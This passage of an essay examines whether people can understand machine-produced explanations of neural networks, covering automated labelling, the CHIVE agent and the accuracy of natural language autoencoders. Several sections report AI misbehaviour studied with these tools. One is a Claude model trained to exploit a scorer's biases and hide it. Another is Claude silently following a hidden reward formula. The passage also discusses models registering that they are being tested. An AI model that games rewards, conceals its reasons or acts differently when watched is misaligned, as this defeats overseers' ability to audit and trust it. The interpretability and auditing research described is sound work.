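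Theory has come closest to explaining a mechanism in the case of networks that do modular arithmetic. Nanda and colleagues found by inspection that their network used waves to add, and theorists have since begun to derive from the mathematics of training why such waves appear. They can do this partly because the data is a table of sums, whose structure they can write down completely. To do the same for a model that translates contracts, they would need an equally exact description of what a contract in French has in common with its English translation, and nobody has one.

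## If machines produce the explanations, do humans understand?

Researchers increasingly use AI models to look for descriptions that nobody can yet give, such as exactly what a French contract has in common with its English translation. A large model may have many millions of features, too many for people to study by hand. If machines do the studying, people might end up with an explanation of a network that only the machines can follow.

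### Brains with tools

Boudry and colleagues would find machine-produced explanations partly familiar, because they distinguish the limits of an unaided brain from those of a brain with aids. Human eyes can't detect X-rays, but film turns them into a visible image, so it would be odd to call X-rays inaccessible to humans. Writing extends memory in a similar way. No scientist could model the Earth's climate in their head, but scientists can write down the equations and let a computer solve them. Other people are an aid too. Probably no single physicist understands every detail of the work that led to the discovery of the Higgs boson, but physicists understand it collectively.

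On this view, we can't infer much about what humans can understand from the limits of one unaided brain. Boudry and colleagues add that people can keep combining these aids and inventing new ones. They compare other animals' minds to an adding machine, which can do only one job, and human thought to a general-purpose computer, which can run any program if it has enough memory and time.

The comparison is suggestive but incomplete. A person with pencil, paper and unlimited time could calculate every step a language model takes and still have no idea how it translates a contract. Tools that only add computing power therefore don't remove opacity. Better notation can remove it. When researchers rearranged the numbers in a network that multiplies, an apparent mess became a few clean waves. Whether an aid extends understanding depends on what it shows the person using it.

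### Four colours and nearly two thousand cases

According to the four-colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that countries sharing a border have different colours. The proof starts by supposing that some maps need five colours and taking the smallest of them. This map can't contain a country with three or fewer neighbours. If it did, one could remove that country, colour the smaller map with four colours, and put the country back in a colour its neighbours don't use.

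Every map has at least one country with five or fewer neighbours, so a proof still has to cover only countries with four or five. Alfred Kempe published an argument for both cases in 1879, but Percy Heawood found a mistake in the five-neighbour case eleven years later. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken avoided the problem by using a list of nearly 2,000 arrangements of countries. They showed that the smallest map needing five colours would have to contain at least one arrangement on the list. A computer then took more than a thousand hours to confirm that such a map could contain none of them.

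Mathematicians can use this theorem and explain the strategy behind its proof. But anyone who asks why four colours are enough soon finds that the only answer left is that every case on the list works out. The computer mostly made the result usable, and using a result is different from understanding it.

Later work made the theorem more certain without making it much clearer. Four mathematicians reduced the list to 633 arrangements in the 1990s, and in 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a version of the proof that a general-purpose proof checker could verify line by line. People no longer have to trust the programs that worked through the cases, only a much smaller program that checks logical steps. There may be no short reason why four colours are enough, in which case even a cleverer mathematician could not find one.

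Machines that explain networks might find a concept that people can learn, or return a very long list of cases.

### Machines that label, experiment and translate

In the simplest kind of automated interpretability, a language model labels features. Researchers at OpenAI tried this in 2023 on the neurons of GPT-2. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, note a weakness that the OpenAI researchers had acknowledged. A label can correctly predict when a neuron will be active because it describes something that merely tends to occur alongside what the neuron responds to, and the label may then fail on a different kind of text.

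AI agents can also run experiments. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes CHIVE, a system that samples a model's answers to many prompts, picks out a surprising behaviour, and has an agent edit the prompt in 5 to 15 ways to find the cause. A complete investigation costs a dollar or two. In one investigation, Google's model Gemma 3 27B had to explain a script containing a function, randomNum(max, min), that multiplies a random fraction by its first input, rounds down and adds the second. With inputs of 10 and 2, the function returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma usually gave the range as 2 to 9. When the agent renamed the inputs "a" and "b", the error fell from 26 answers out of 30 to 1, showing that the names "max" and "min" had caused it.

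A machine found that explanation, and any programmer can understand it in a minute. But it explains only how the model's answers depend on its prompt. Karvonen and colleagues say that CHIVE's explanations don't describe the model's internal computation.

The most ambitious tools translate internal activity into sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, made such a translator at Anthropic from two copies of the model they wanted to explain. One copy, the verbalizer, receives the model's activity at a single word and writes a short description of it. The other, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to reproduce the activity. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, which the researchers measure as

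1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − m‖²),

where h is the original activity, ĥ the reconstruction and m the average activity. Always guessing the average would score 0, and a perfect reconstruction would score 1. The translators for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

Accurate reconstruction doesn't require the descriptions to be true, or even readable. So the researchers first trained both copies on another Claude model's summaries of text, then penalised the verbalizer for drifting from that style. In some early runs without the summaries, the descriptions turned into gibberish while the score went up.

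Even so, the translations have led researchers to discoveries. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the translations contained references to Russian long before the answer began. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore suspected that someone had translated the prompts in some training examples into English but left the responses in their original language. They looked for such examples and found them.

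They also tested whether AI agents could use the translator to audit a model. Researchers had trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to exploit supposed biases in the program that scored its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. Some agents with the translator worked out the cause of the model's behavior without seeing any of the training data, but agents with sparse autoencoders did not reliably do so.

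### How accurate are the translations?

Many of the statements in these translations are false. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that 64% of the claims Anthropic's Opus 4.6 translator made about general themes were plausible, compared with 28% of those about people, places and other entities and 24% of those about details. Publicly released translators for smaller models do worse. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) examined four of them in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* and found that over three-quarters of the assertions were unsupported or contradicted by the text the model was reading. One text said that Jonn Hart's real name was Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the translation gave it as Kristopher Ellis and, a few words later, as Tracy Ellzell.

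The same translations contained a lot of correct information. Another language model, given only a translation, picked the passage's true continuation from ten candidates at least 96% of the time.

These tests compare the translation with the text because nobody has an independent list of what the activity contains. If the model misread a name, a statement that is wrong about the text could still describe the activity correctly. Misreading is unlikely to explain most of the errors, and it is hard to see how two invented names for the same man could both be faithful reports of the activity.

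The training method helps to explain why false statements survive, because naming the wrong king from the right dynasty still points the reconstructor towards the right kind of activity. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims one at a time, removing a true claim usually worsened the reconstruction most, but removing a false claim on a related subject worsened it more than removing an unrelated one.

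True statements can also go unrewarded. In an example from Lek and colleagues, the activity is equally likely to point in any of four directions, (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). The statement "It is horizontal" rules out two of them. But the reconstructor has to give a single answer of length 1, and the two remaining directions are opposites, so its average squared error is 2 with or without the statement. Lek and colleagues designed a training method that does reward such statements. Across three models, the method kept most of the gain in useful information while slowing the growth of unsupported claims.

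*How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes a more drastic test on a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers deliberately began one translator's training with false summaries. By the end of training, it scored 0.68 for reconstruction, against 0.70 for a normal translator, although 99.3% of its statements were implausible. The score may be high partly because even the false summaries usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, which helps reconstruction a great deal. But the result means a good reconstruction score is no evidence that a translation is true.

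A related weakness appears when a translation is used to settle a specific question. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, used one translator's own reconstructor to compare descriptions. The correct description matched the activity better than descriptions of other activity in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative differed in one false claim, the correct description matched better 60.2% of the time. This result is hard to distinguish from guessing, because it rests on 35 comparisons and has a standard error of 6.7 percentage points.

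*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) reports that a language model that saw only the text did as well as earlier translation methods, or better, on some common tests. A translator could therefore pass these tests by recovering the text from the activity and commenting on that. But the text alone can't explain every translation. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), researchers gave identical text to three versions of a model, each trained to hint at a different secret word, and got three different translations. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also reports recovering the secret word from most models of this kind, though the translators were worse than the best existing methods at detecting a broader change in behaviour.

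Information from inside a model doesn't always help people or machines predict what the model will do. Karvonen and colleagues gave an AI agent a conversation and asked whether a particular edit to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. The agent's predictions were no better when it could use a natural language translator, a sparse autoencoder or a third tool for reading the model's activity. The translations usually mentioned both the thing the edit would change and the behaviour, but they stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. The agent could read the activity but not alter it, so the study didn't test whether these tools help with interventions.

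### An opaque author

The verbalizer is a modified copy of the model it describes, so anyone who can't explain how that model turns a question into an answer can't explain how the verbalizer turns activity into a sentence. A second verbalizer could describe what happens inside the first, but then someone would have to explain the second. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their verbalizer is a black box. They can't tell which part of the activity produced which part of a description, and the verbalizer might add inferences of its own.

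Šekrst and Geld explain that someone who relies on the reconstruction score may know which state the model is in but have no good reason to believe the translation's account of what that state does. Suppose a translation links some activity to apologetic words such as "sorry" and to an attempt by the model to break bad news gently. The link to apologetic words may be all the reconstructor needs to identify the activity. If someone replaced the rest with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, the score would change only as much as the new words changed the reconstruction.

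People can test an explanation without trusting its author. Gonthier's proof checker works the same way no matter how anyone found the proof. Likewise, a programmer who doubts CHIVE's account of the "max" and "min" error can rename the inputs and count the mistakes.

Interventions extend this reply to internal activity. In one of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' experiments, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Claude nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The translation did mention it. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the translation, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference to Claude's activity. It then gave odd numbers much more often. The edit said nothing about which number to choose, so this is good evidence that the activity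 carried information about the reward and that Claude's choice depended on it. (The original behaviour was sensitive to small changes in the prompt.)

The reply works less well when several explanations predict the same result. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined whether Claude registers that it is being tested when its answers don't mention it. References to testing appeared in the translations more often on safety tests than in ordinary use, and tended to become rarer when the researchers made the prompts more realistic. Šekrst and Geld object that activity registering only that a prompt looks artificial would show the same pattern. Better experiments could separate some of these possibilities, for example by using artificial-looking prompts from real users. But nobody has a record of a released model's hidden aims or deliberate deception to check the translations against. These are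 the cases for which people most want such a tool.

The amount of text is another problem. Each word or word fragment in a conversation can have a translation about 500 fragments long, so a conversation of 10,000 fragments would produce five million, or roughly 250 hours of reading. Researchers therefore use other models to read and grade the translations, which again raises the question of whether to trust a model. They can check a sample themselves. Two of the Anthropic researchers graded 186 descriptions for references to testing and agreed with the automatic grader on 97%. That is reassuring about ordinary cases, but if the grader failed on a kind of description that appeared once in a thousand, a random sample of 186 would have about an 83% chance of containing no example of it.

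An explanation could pass every test without people understanding it. If a machine produced a formula with ten thousand terms that correctly predicted the effect of every intervention, people could rely on it, as they do on the four-colour theorem, without being able to say why it works.

### Does anyone need to understand?

Matthew Schwartz, a physicist at Harvard, doubts that people should expect to understand the explanations machines produce. His example in *Should artificial intelligence be interpretable to humans?* (Schwartz, 2022) is the top quark, an unstable particle that physicists identify from its debris. Physicists traditionally look for familiar signs, such as evidence of another particle, the W boson. A neural network trained on simulated collisions, with no physics built in, does significantly better.

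Schwartz argues that when researchers try to reduce the network's method to a few quantities they understand, the network always does better than those quantities alone, and that this margin is the source of its power. He expects the margin to grow. He also thinks that even the ideas physicists prize most, such as symmetry, may be aids for human minds. Electromagnetic fields behave the same whether or not anyone knows about relativity, but symmetry makes the physics easier for people to understand. Machines might have concepts more powerful than symmetry that no human could ever grasp.

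This is close to a claim of cognitive closure, but Schwartz's evidence doesn't establish it. He points out that language models had been growing about tenfold a year, while the brains of human ancestors took ten million years to triple in size. Such growth might let a machine hold far more than a person can, but that would be a limit on human capacity rather than cognitive closure. The network's advantage with top quarks could likewise come from thousands of small correlations that a physicist could understand one at a time.

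Schwartz also disputes Mario Krenn and colleagues' proposal that a machine which understands something should be able to explain it to a person. The proposal resembles the saying that scientists understand a concept only if they can explain it to a child. Schwartz answers that a child and a Nobel laureate have the same kind of brain, and that nobody expects to teach calculus to a cat. Boudry and colleagues would say that cats lack the writing, mathematics and collaborators that let people do more than their brains could alone. Neither comparison shows what a machine could teach a person, which researchers can only find out by trying.

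Schwartz looks forward to reading AI research that goes beyond what he can comprehend. That attitude does little harm in the study of top quarks, because physicists can measure a network's accuracy on simulated collisions for which they already know the answer. Developers who want to know whether a model would behave differently when nobody is watching have no known answers to check against, so they need an explanation they can follow much more than the physicists do.
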